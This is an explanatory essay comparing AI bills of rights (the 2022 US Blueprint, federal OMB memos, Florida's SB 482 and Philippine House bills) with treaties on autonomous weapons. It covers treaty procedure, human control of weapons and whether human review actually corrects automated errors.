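# AI bills of rights and treaties on autonomous weapons and advanced AI: what they would cover and whether they could work

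## Kinds of instrument and how each binds

An AI bill of rights is a list of protections for people whose lives an automated system affects, such as the right to be told that a machine took part in a decision and to appeal to a person. A treaty on autonomous weapons or advanced AI would set out what states, and through them armies and companies, must never build or do. An autonomous weapon is roughly one that picks and attacks its own targets once someone has activated it, though official definitions vary. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models and their successors.

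The campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, when by its own account none yet existed, and the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. Bills of rights and treaties are both "instruments", a loose word for any agreed text that sets rules, whether or not it has legal force. The kind of rule an instrument contains is separate from how firmly that rule binds, and much confusion comes from treating the two as one.

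### Rights, prohibitions and duties of human control

A right belongs to a person, who can invoke it. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) presents the White House text as a way to protect the rights of the American public. Some writers use "AI bill of rights" for rights that AI systems themselves might hold, which is a different subject. HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) highlights the clauses that matter most to a company. Under these, people should know that an automated system is in use, understand how it contributes to the outcome, be able to opt out "where appropriate", and be able to reach a person who can put things right. Rights of this type allow the system to stay in use. A bank, for example, could go on scoring loan applicants by algorithm so long as it told them, explained the score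 and had someone available to hear complaints.

A prohibition, or red line, rules out a use or behaviour whatever its benefits. It applies without anyone having to complain first, and no explanation makes a violation acceptable. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a binding international ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons.

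The duty of human control falls between the two. It allows the system to operate but requires that a person judge what it does and be able to limit or stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2024 White House framework that bars federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is worded as a prohibition, but in substance it is a duty to keep a person involved. Drafters can often write the same rule either way, since forbidding weapons that nobody controls amounts to requiring control over weapons. The choice still matters for inspection, because an inspector can look for a forbidden object, while a duty of control concerns how people use a permitted one, and the same drone could be used in compliance one day and in violation the next.

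### From principles to binding treaties

Statements of principle are the weakest instruments. The White House released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to help guide the design and use of automated systems, but a company may ignore this guidance without breaking any law. Still, principles are quick to issue and can supply wording for a later statute.

A political declaration is a public commitment by states that creates no legal duty. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, as they did at Rio in 1992. But some documents with that title are binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a treaty. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding at first, but parts of it later gained some binding force through custom,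 meaning general practice that states accept as law. Whether a declaration binds depends on what its parties intended, which the guide says is often hard to establish.

A statute is a law that one legislature passes. It binds people and companies within that legislature's jurisdiction, and courts or regulators can enforce it with fines and orders. Its weaknesses are that it has little force abroad and that the next legislature can repeal it.

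The most binding instrument is the treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules about treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol, charter or convention can also qualify. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it (Article 27). A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34), though one of its rules can still bind that state if the rule has separately become customary international law. A state that joins may be able to enter a reservation, which excludes a provision in its own case. The treaty can forbid reservations, and no reservation may defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

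This ranking measures legal duty, which is a poor guide to effect. Companies do not become parties to treaties between states. A treaty affects an arms manufacturer or an AI developer when the company's own government passes a law to carry it out, so the top instrument in the ranking usually depends on the one below it. A statute with a well-staffed regulator may well constrain a company more than a treaty that nobody checks.

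### The life of a treaty

A treaty begins with a mandate, which is a decision by a group of states to negotiate on a particular subject. This decision is political, and the Vienna Convention has no rule for it. Efforts to make a treaty can fail at this stage. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

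The negotiation that follows can be slow. In 2006, UN members pledged to work towards a binding text on the trade in conventional arms, but a conference in July 2012 failed to finish one. Kimball's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly* reports that when delegates met again in March 2013, the chair, Australian diplomat Peter Woolcott, took them through three revised drafts in two weeks.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but binds nobody. Signature comes next, and for most large treaties it does not bind the state to the full terms either. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it has decided whether to join. Signature can follow adoption quickly. Negotiators concluded the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 governments had signed it in Ottawa by the end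 of December, according to CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*.

A state that ratifies a treaty consents to be bound by it. The delay between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A state that has consented to a treaty is not bound by it until the treaty enters into force. Unless the treaty specifies otherwise, that happens only once every negotiating state has consented, so drafters nearly always set a threshold. The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force ninety days after its fiftieth ratification. Some treaties also require particular kinds of state to be among those that ratify. This guards against a treaty made up entirely of countries with nothing to give up, but it lets the states whose ratification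 is required delay the treaty for everyone else.

The last step is withdrawal, which is lawful only as the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows. Five states recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, the largest set of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each notice began a six-month waiting period. The three Baltic states ceased to be parties on 27 December, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and a 2026 statement from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention confirms that all five have left.

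The mine ban does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war, so Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. The other parties answered that the text does not provide for suspension.

This episode suggests that a treaty does bind its members, but that they can leave it. Some 160 states stayed in, and those that left followed the procedure and gave their neighbours six months' warning. But they left when they thought they might need the weapon, which is when a ban is supposed to hold.

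### Consensus and majority

Under a consensus rule, the chair asks whether anyone objects instead of calling a vote, and a single objection blocks the decision. Under a majority rule, a decision can pass over the objections of a minority. By default, Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires all participating states to consent to a text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule.

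The Arms Trade Treaty went through both procedures, consensus and majority vote, within a week, so it allows a close comparison. On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to Woolcott's final draft, and he ruled that there was no consensus. Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes at the time, and Syria's government needed weapons from abroad to fight an uprising. The consensus rule had given a veto to states whose arms supplies the treaty threatened. Some ninety governments then asked for the same text to go to the UN General Assembly, where it needed only a majority. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions (United Nations, *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*, 2013).

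Nicaragua's delegate warned that adopting the treaty by vote invited political abuse and threw away the chance of making it universal, and Cuba's complained that some countries had forced the decision. They had a point about universality. Russia and China, both major arms exporters, abstained, according to Newser's *UN Adopts Landmark Arms Treaty*, and the vote did not bind either of them.

Adopting a treaty never puts a state under a duty, so this one did not yet bind even the 154 states that voted for it. A majority cannot impose a treaty on a state that refuses to ratify it, so a consensus rule in effect protects each state's power to stop other states from having a text to join. The best argument for accepting that drawback is that a text which survives every objection has at least a chance of being ratified by the powers whose weapons matter most.

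States can also leave the forum and negotiate a treaty elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* describes how some ninety countries, most of them already in favour of a ban, agreed the text of the mine ban in a Canadian-led process. The United States never joined. An absence like that matters less when many armies hold the weapon, because the treaty still covers a great deal of it. If only a handful of states can build a technology, a treaty on it would cover very little without them.

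### The law of war and the place of the human

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, already limits how any weapon may be used, including autonomous ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* sets out its core rules. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. They must also take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, including checking that a target is what they think it is. These rules bind all sides equally, whoever started the war. Apart from some duties to prepare in peacetime, they apply only in armed conflict, which leaves much of policing outside them. States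 are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules and must punish the gravest violations as war crimes.

The Swedish organisation Diakonia notes that attackers must suspend a strike if new information suggests it would be unlawful, so a person or machine must keep monitoring the situation after the order to attack. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a robot could not make such judgements, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding intentions. That argument could fail as machines improve, but the organisation's concern about accountability is harder to answer. If a weapon chooses its own target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each say, with some justification, that they did not make the choice.

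The usual vocabulary for human involvement is decades old. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence written for NASA. Human Rights Watch defines three categories that people often use for robotic weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without any human input. Militaries have an obvious reason to gradually reduce human involvement, because doing so speeds up decisions. DiNapoli quotes the general in charge of North American air defence telling senators in 2020 that the country had to move from humans in the loop to humans on it, to decide "at the speed of relevance".

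Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which decision is being considered. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of an air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires; the missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and steers itself in. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the final guidance. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of managing its speed. He adds that the phrase has no threshold for how much human involvement counts, and he wants the Pentagon to replace it with "meaningful human control", judged across a system's development as well as its use.

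His criticism is partly persuasive, although "meaningful" needs a threshold too. The problem is worst in the middle category, where an operator with two seconds to veto each strike is formally on the loop. Human Rights Watch classed weapons with so little supervision as fully autonomous. It could cite even an army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons for the view that a human who merely rubber-stamps attacks is no real check.

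### Five questions for any instrument

Titles and slogans settle little, so it helps to ask of every text what it covers, what it exempts, whom it binds, what the human must do, and how anyone would find out about a breach.

The mine ban treaty prohibits the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. It exempts anti-vehicle mines and lets parties keep a small stock for training. It binds only the states that have joined, which do not include the United States. It has no clause on human control, but its definition in effect requires it, because mines that a soldier detonates by command fall outside the ban. To detect breaches, the treaty relies heavily on regular reports from the parties, so an outsider who suspects a state of cheating has to start with that state's own account.

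## The 2022 US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, has no legal force, unlike the mine ban. In its legal disclaimer, Nelson and colleagues describe it as a white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government or a private company. The office had announced the project a year earlier, according to *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group. HR Policy Association, which represents employers, called the word "blueprint" a step back from what the White House had first proposed. Legislators in Florida and the Philippines have since reused the name "AI Bill of Rights" for bills.

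The Blueprint covers automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. A system is automated if it uses computation to determine outcomes, help with decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It does not have to use machine learning, because simpler tools can do the same harm, so a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants would qualify. The Blueprint excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. An appendix lists examples of covered systems, including credit scoring, tenant screening and electricity grid controls.

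### A rejected rental application

Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat. The landlord buys a score from a screening company, the score is low, and she receives a form rejection. She doesn't know that the company's software has added the eviction record of someone with the same name to her file.

Under the first principle, safe and effective systems, she could expect that someone had tested the software before it was used to assess her. The company would have to consult the people the software was likely to affect, test it under conditions close to real use, and compare the results with the process it replaced, such as a letting agent reading forms. If the software did worse, the company should be prepared not to release it. Outside evaluators, including researchers and journalists, should have access to the software. A decent test might well have shown that it matched records by name alone.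 But nobody has to run one, and she cannot demand the results.

The second principle is protection from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The company would have to look for proxies, which are data that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic, as a postcode can with race, because deleting race from the data would not be enough. It would also compare outcomes between groups, prefer the candidate model with the least adverse impact, and justify in writing any disparity that remained. Nelson and colleagues cite a loan-pricing model that considered applicants' education and was much more likely to quote higher prices to people who had attended a historically Black college, even after controlling for other credit factors. The rental applicant does have a legal remedy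 here, because federal fair housing law already forbids racial discrimination by landlords. But she would struggle to prove discrimination, because a single rejected applicant cannot see a pattern without the company's disparity tests, which the Blueprint recommends publishing "whenever possible".

Data privacy, the third principle, would limit the company to data strictly necessary for its purpose. She should be able to see her file, correct it and learn who else has access to it. If she withdrew consent, the company should remove her data, even from models trained on it, where the law permits. The Blueprint sets stricter rules for "sensitive domains". Its definition names health, family planning, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance, but not housing. Because the list is open-ended and her bank records would count as financial data anyway, she could argue that the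 stricter rules apply. A job applicant would not have to make that argument, since the definition names employment.

Under the fourth principle, notice and explanation, the landlord should also tell the applicant, before or during the scoring, that software is involved, and name the system's designer and user. She should get an explanation with the decision or soon after, even if the score was only one of several factors. Nelson and colleagues show why this matters with the case of an older client with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already gives rental applicants part of this protection. A landlord who turns an applicant down because of a screening company's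 report must tell her so, and she can dispute errors in the report.

The fifth principle, human alternatives, consideration and fallback, would let her ask for a person to handle her application from the start, "where appropriate", without being penalized for asking. After a rejection, she could appeal to someone trained to question the software. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, the full text of this principle, also requires that a successful appeal change the record throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old decision and guard against a repeat, so the false eviction should not count against her next application. A person could probably fix this error in minutes by looking up the court file. But the Blueprint gives her nobody else to contact if the landlord never answers.

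### Police, intelligence and defence

The appendix also lists predictive policing, real-time facial recognition, licence plate readers and ankle monitors among the systems the Blueprint should cover. But the disclaimer removes most of this coverage, because it states that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. Police may withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. On defence and national security, the Blueprint defers to policies that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wrote for themselves, though it may "inform" those policies where feasible.

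Some secrecy is reasonable, since a suspect under lawful surveillance cannot expect to be told about it. But this justifies delaying notice, and the disclaimer goes well beyond that. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the principles but insisted that there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs", as quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The drafters answered that agencies remain subject to courts, privacy oversight and existing executive orders even where the principles do not apply, which is true but was equally true before the Blueprint.

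### No enforcement, too broad, bad for innovation

The obvious complaint about the Blueprint was its lack of enforcement. Officials presented the document as a call to action, according to The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights*, and Alondra Nelson, who led the work, told reporters that people "can and should expect better and demand better from our technologies". Officials also expected agencies to enforce the ideas sector by sector, as Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported. The housing department, for instance, could investigate algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. Axios doubted that voluntary rules could work at all while some companies were racing to deploy. Sector-by-sector enforcement is the better answer to the complaint, but it relies on powers that agencies already had and on an administration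 that wants to use them.

The Blueprint's broad definition of an automated system is reasonably defensible, although it could be said to cover nearly all software. The second half of the test excludes systems that have no meaningful effect on people's lives, and safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm. A narrow definition would also have encouraged companies to relabel their products to avoid it. The drawback of a broad one is that the same long list of expectations applies to a small landlord and a national credit bureau, and only the word "proportionate" distinguishes between them.

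Nelson and colleagues opened their announcement with the benefits of AI, such as early cancer detection, and the Blueprint compares AI with cars, which have improved rapidly under strict safety standards. The comparison is fair, but car safety standards are compulsory, so it is a better argument for regulation than for a white paper. The Trump administration later took the opposite view and told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI.

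### From white paper to agency rules

On the day of the launch, EPIC called the Blueprint a significant step but added that the government's own systems had to meet its goals. The Blueprint had the most effect on those systems. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP’s Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) describes the order as extending the Blueprint's recommendations and calling on companies to test their systems and report the results.

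In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued binding rules for agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum practices for uses of AI that affect the public's rights and safety. An agency that could not meet them had to stop using the system. When a commenter questioned OMB's authority to require this, OMB (2024) cited the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020.

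President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. A second order, signed on 23 January, began a review of those policies. The budget office could rewrite its memo, but Congress had required it by statute to have one. On 3 April 2025 the office's director, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, which as of late 2026 is still the main federal rule on agencies' use of AI. Brookings found it similar to Biden's memo.

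The tone did change, with the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recasting each agency's chief AI officer as a "change agent" and advocate for AI. Biden's memo had separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety, which the new memo merges into a single "high-impact" category (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, housing, employment, health or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for these uses, and must safely discontinue any use that falls short. The practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued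 monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to human review and appeal, and a way for the public to give feedback.

A good deal of the Blueprint survives in this list, though unevenly.

| Blueprint principle | What federal agencies must do for high-impact AI | What the memo does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Test before use, assess impact, monitor afterwards | Access for outside evaluators (the independent reviewer works for the agency) |
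| Protection from discrimination | Assess effects on civil rights and describe plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination | A comparison of results between groups, or a search for proxies |
| Data privacy | Assess effects on privacy, and obey existing privacy law | Individual consent, or deletion from trained models |
| Notice and explanation | Publish an inventory of AI uses and a summary of each waiver | Telling a person that AI was used, or why it led to the decision |
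| Human alternatives | Offer timely human review and appeal "when appropriate", and train operators | A right to opt out |

The losses under the fourth principle weaken the fifth, because a person who does not know that software was used in a decision has little reason to ask for a human to check it. The memo mentions notice and opting out only in its rules for pilot projects, under which people should have both "when possible". Pilots are otherwise exempt from the minimum practices.

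None of this helps the woman with the false eviction record, because a private landlord is not a federal agency. If she were asking a federal agency for public housing, she should get a human review, because under the memo AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding access to public housing. The memo does not cover a local housing authority making the same decision for itself. It also does not cover software that only applies rules people wrote, though the Blueprint would have covered such software. She could not sue even a federal agency under the memo, because it creates no rights for the public.

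The replacement memo is stricter than the Blueprint on policing. The Blueprint disclaimed any limit on lawful police work, whereas Vought presumes that facial recognition, crime forecasting and risk assessments of individuals are high-impact when federal law enforcement relies on them, so the minimum practices apply. The memo does not cover state and local police or AI in national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

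A separate memo covers the language models that agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their contracting policies and to let staff report outputs that violate them. The memo regulates what vendors supply and gives affected members of the public no rights to invoke. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

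### Ways around the minimum practices

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding, in a written assessment, that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. These conditions are reasonable on paper. However, FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security updated its own AI directive in October 2026 to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it. That includes the ban on prohibited uses, which is hardly a red line if one official can waive it.

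Agencies can also decide that a system is not high-impact, which depends largely on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI output is no longer its principal basis.

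Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the guidance broadly useful but objected to this part. He argued that an AI summary and recommendation will obviously influence who gets the job, yet the tool would escape testing and monitoring. His objection looks right. Under Vought's memo, a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and the personnel office itself acknowledged that oversight alone does not exempt a system. The exemption therefore depends on whether the review is independent in practice, and an official who starts from an AI summary of a candidate is already relying on the tool's selection of information.

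### Whether human review corrects errors

The Blueprint treats human review as a safeguard in addition to testing, but under the hiring guidance, human review can be a reason to skip testing. That would be defensible if reviewers reliably caught mistakes, but the Blueprint offers little evidence on whether they do. It supports its fifth principle only with incidents, and the notes cite press reports, official pages and practical guides. It cites no experiment that measured how often reviewers correct wrong outputs or mistakenly overturn right ones.

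Most of the incidents support the principle, because the people affected had no review at all. A fraud detection system for unemployment insurance, for example, wrongly flagged claimants, who had wages withheld and tax refunds seized without a chance to explain themselves. Another case is more troubling for the principle, because people were involved throughout. Hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and marked her as a risk for pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

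Elections are the most encouraging example. Software compares the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file, and it makes more mistakes with some groups, such as voters with disabilities or people who have changed their names. At least 24 states let voters fix a ballot that officials have set aside over a signature, by confirming their identity or signing again. This should work well because the voter knows the right answer and can prove it. Review should also work for the false eviction record, which can be checked against a court file. A prediction that an applicant will miss rent next year is harder to review, because the reviewer has only the data the software used and it is easier to defer to the score.

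This tendency is called automation bias, and the Blueprint calls for recurring training to counter it. It also calls on organisations to publish how many people request human review, how often they have to ask again, and the average and longest waits. Together with data on outcomes, these figures would partly answer the question, but no organisation has to produce them. They would also leave out anyone who never appealed. If software wrongly rejects 100 tenants, ten appeal and a reviewer overturns eight of those rejections, the review would have an 80% success rate, but 92 tenants would still be wrongly rejected.

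Review also costs money. The Blueprint calls for more staff to be available where the stakes are higher, but agencies have been losing staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If other departments are in the same position, officials will keep adopting AI recommendations with less and less time to check them, while their signatures still keep some of those systems out of the high-impact category.

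## Bills named AI Bill of Rights in Florida and the Philippines

Senator Tom Leek filed Florida's Senate Bill 482 in December 2025. Unlike the Blueprint, it was meant to become law. It would have added an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" to the chapter of state law that bans deceptive trade practices. The version that senators passed, the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), lists twelve rights of Florida residents. The next subsection provides that residents may exercise them "in accordance with existing law" and that the section does not create "new or independent rights or entitlements", so the list would have given residents no new grounds to sue.

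The list is also odd. The first item is a right to use AI to improve one's own life and the lives of others. Another is a right to protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking, whether or not the criminal used AI, which Floridians presumably already had. Two concern copyrighted characters, which matter more to film studios than to most residents. Only about four of the twelve rights correspond closely to an operative clause elsewhere in the bill, and those clauses are the ones that would have changed the law.

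### What Florida could have enforced

The longest of these clauses deals with companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. The definition excludes customer service bots and simple voice assistants. Anyone under 18 would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account. The parent could then have obtained copies of every conversation, limited the child's hours, and received an alert if the child expressed a wish to harm themselves or someone else. The platform would have had to remind the child every hour to take a break and that the chatbot was not human. The clause has no exception for a teenager who tells a chatbot about violence at home, so a violent parent could have read that conversation.

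The state's Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general runs, could seek up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation, plus punitive damages if the violations formed a consistent pattern. It could first give the platform 45 days to fix the violation, unless the platform had knowingly disregarded the user's age. Someone acting for the child could also sue for up to $10,000.

Florida State University's College of Law notes that legislators never resolved how platforms would verify ages without creating new privacy risks. The bill prescribes no method. A platform that had no reason to suspect a user was a child would probably avoid the penalty. This spares adults an identity check but also gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

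A broader clause would have required the operator of almost any bot to tell users, at the start and then every hour, that they were not talking to a person. It exempted bots used only by a company's own employees. Under this clause, the department could seek the same $50,000 without proving that the operator knew of the violation, and it could offer the same 45 days. Only the department could enforce the clause, so an adult fooled by a bot could complain to the department but could not sue under the clause.

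The same enforcer and penalty applied to a ban on AI companies selling or disclosing users' personal information in identifiable form, unless federal law specifically authorized it. The drafting is careless because an "artificial intelligence technology company" includes any business that "implements" AI. Read literally, the ban would stop an online shop that uses AI to manage its stock from giving a customer's address to a courier.

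Of the bill's provisions, individuals could have used the likeness clause most directly. If an advertiser used AI to generate someone's face without consent, that person could have asked a court to stop the advert and award damages, including the fee they might reasonably have charged. If the person was a member of the armed forces, the court could have added a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. News reports would have been exempt under certain conditions. But Florida law already bans the commercial use of a person's likeness without consent, so the clause would mostly have confirmed that the ban covers images made with AI.

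The last main clause would have barred public bodies, starting in July 2026, from buying AI from companies that the government of a "foreign country of concern" owns or controls, or that have their legal or business home in such a country. A vendor's representative would have had to sign an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that the vendor was not such a company. The bill added no new fine. This clause is a security rule for procurement and does not clearly protect anyone's rights.

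None of these clauses would have helped the woman whose rental application failed because of someone else's eviction record. She never talked to a bot, and the bill gave her no right to have her score explained or to appeal to a person.

### Two Senate votes and none in the House

The bill cleared two Senate committees without a vote against and passed the full chamber by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's official bill history, *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026). The House did not take it up, and it died there on 13 March. A similar House bill died in a subcommittee the same day.

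Governor Ron DeSantis tried again in April, adding the bill to a special session he had called to redraw the state's congressional districts. The Senate passed the new version, SB 2-D, by 37 to 1 on 28 April, as BillSponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026) records. But the House speaker, Daniel Perez, had announced that the House would not consider it, and it died in a House subcommittee the next day.

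Supporters mostly argued that AI can deceive people and put children at risk. Senate President Ben Albritton said people have a right to know whether they are communicating with a person or a computer, and that it was immoral for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment (The Capitolist, *Florida Senate passes AI Bill of Rights*). Leek saw an "inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain a relationship that the user believes is real (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*).

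Perez replied that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government, because otherwise there would be fifty different state proposals. That is a reasonable worry about rules for how companies build a model, since they sell the same model everywhere. It is less convincing for a rule requiring a notice that the user is talking to a machine, since a company could display the same notice in every state.

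Party politics probably mattered at least as much as either argument. Caputo says the House under Perez opposed most of the governor's ideas, and that the Trump administration contacted Perez to discourage the bill. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* attributes the defeat to the governor's fading influence, and the House refused his bill on vaccine mandates the same day. DeSantis accused the House of caving in to Big Tech. The defeat is therefore weak evidence about whether legislators objected to the bill's contents.

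### The federal effort to stop state AI laws

Perez was relying on pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In April 2026 the federal effort consisted of an executive order from President Trump and proposed legislation to limit what states could pass. An executive order can direct federal agencies and pressure states, but it cannot by itself override a state statute. The administration needs Congress to do that, or an agency using powers Congress has given it.

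By December 2026 the effort had not stopped states from regulating AI. Illinois enacted a law on large AI developers in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's law on such developers is in force and that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three main proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable AI had not become law, and none of them would override stronger state laws, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains. Congress had still not agreed on the national approach to which Perez had deferred.

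### The Philippine bills

The Philippine bills follow the Blueprint much more closely. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) identifies five rights in House Bills 2827 and 3195: to know, to a remedy, to protection from unsafe systems, to privacy and to freedom from algorithmic discrimination. Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026) lists six in House Bill 2827 because it counts the right to appeal or contest separately. One of that bill's sponsors has also highlighted support for displaced workers and a right to choose a human alternative (Manila Bulletin, *AI Bill of Rights needed to protect Pinoy netizens*, 2026).

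| Blueprint principle | Florida SB 482 | House Bills 2827 and 3195 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | No general right; safeguards for children using companion chatbots | Right to protection from unsafe systems |
| Protection from discrimination | None | Right to freedom from algorithmic discrimination |
| Data privacy | Right to know about data collection and to expect protection of the data | Right to privacy |
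| Notice and explanation | Right to know that one is talking to AI, or that a political advert used it; no explanation of decisions | Right to know |
| Human alternatives | None, though parents could opt children out of AI tools at school | Right to a remedy; House Bill 2827 adds a human alternative and appeal |

Florida's drafters dropped protection from discrimination, the explanation of decisions and human review. They kept notice, but people would learn that they are talking to an AI rather than that software helped to decide something about them. The change fits the legislators' main concerns, which were young people and chatbots, but it leaves out most of the systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or a flat.

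A more detailed draft keeps the Philippine rights, but they are not yet law. All the AI bills were still pending in April 2026 (Tupaz, *Philippines AI Note*, 2026). A House working group that first met on 12 March has merged 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech into one substitute, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act (Negros Now Daily, *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation*). The group met for the second time on 13 July (UP CIDS, *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*, 2026), and in August Ferrer and Tupaz were still discussing the bill of rights as a proposal.

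Javier Miguel Benitez, who chairs the group, told a business summit that the law should regulate risk without stifling innovation, The Manila Times (2026) reported. More of the draft's provisions promote AI than restrict it, for example by funding computing access for Filipino researchers, according to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026).

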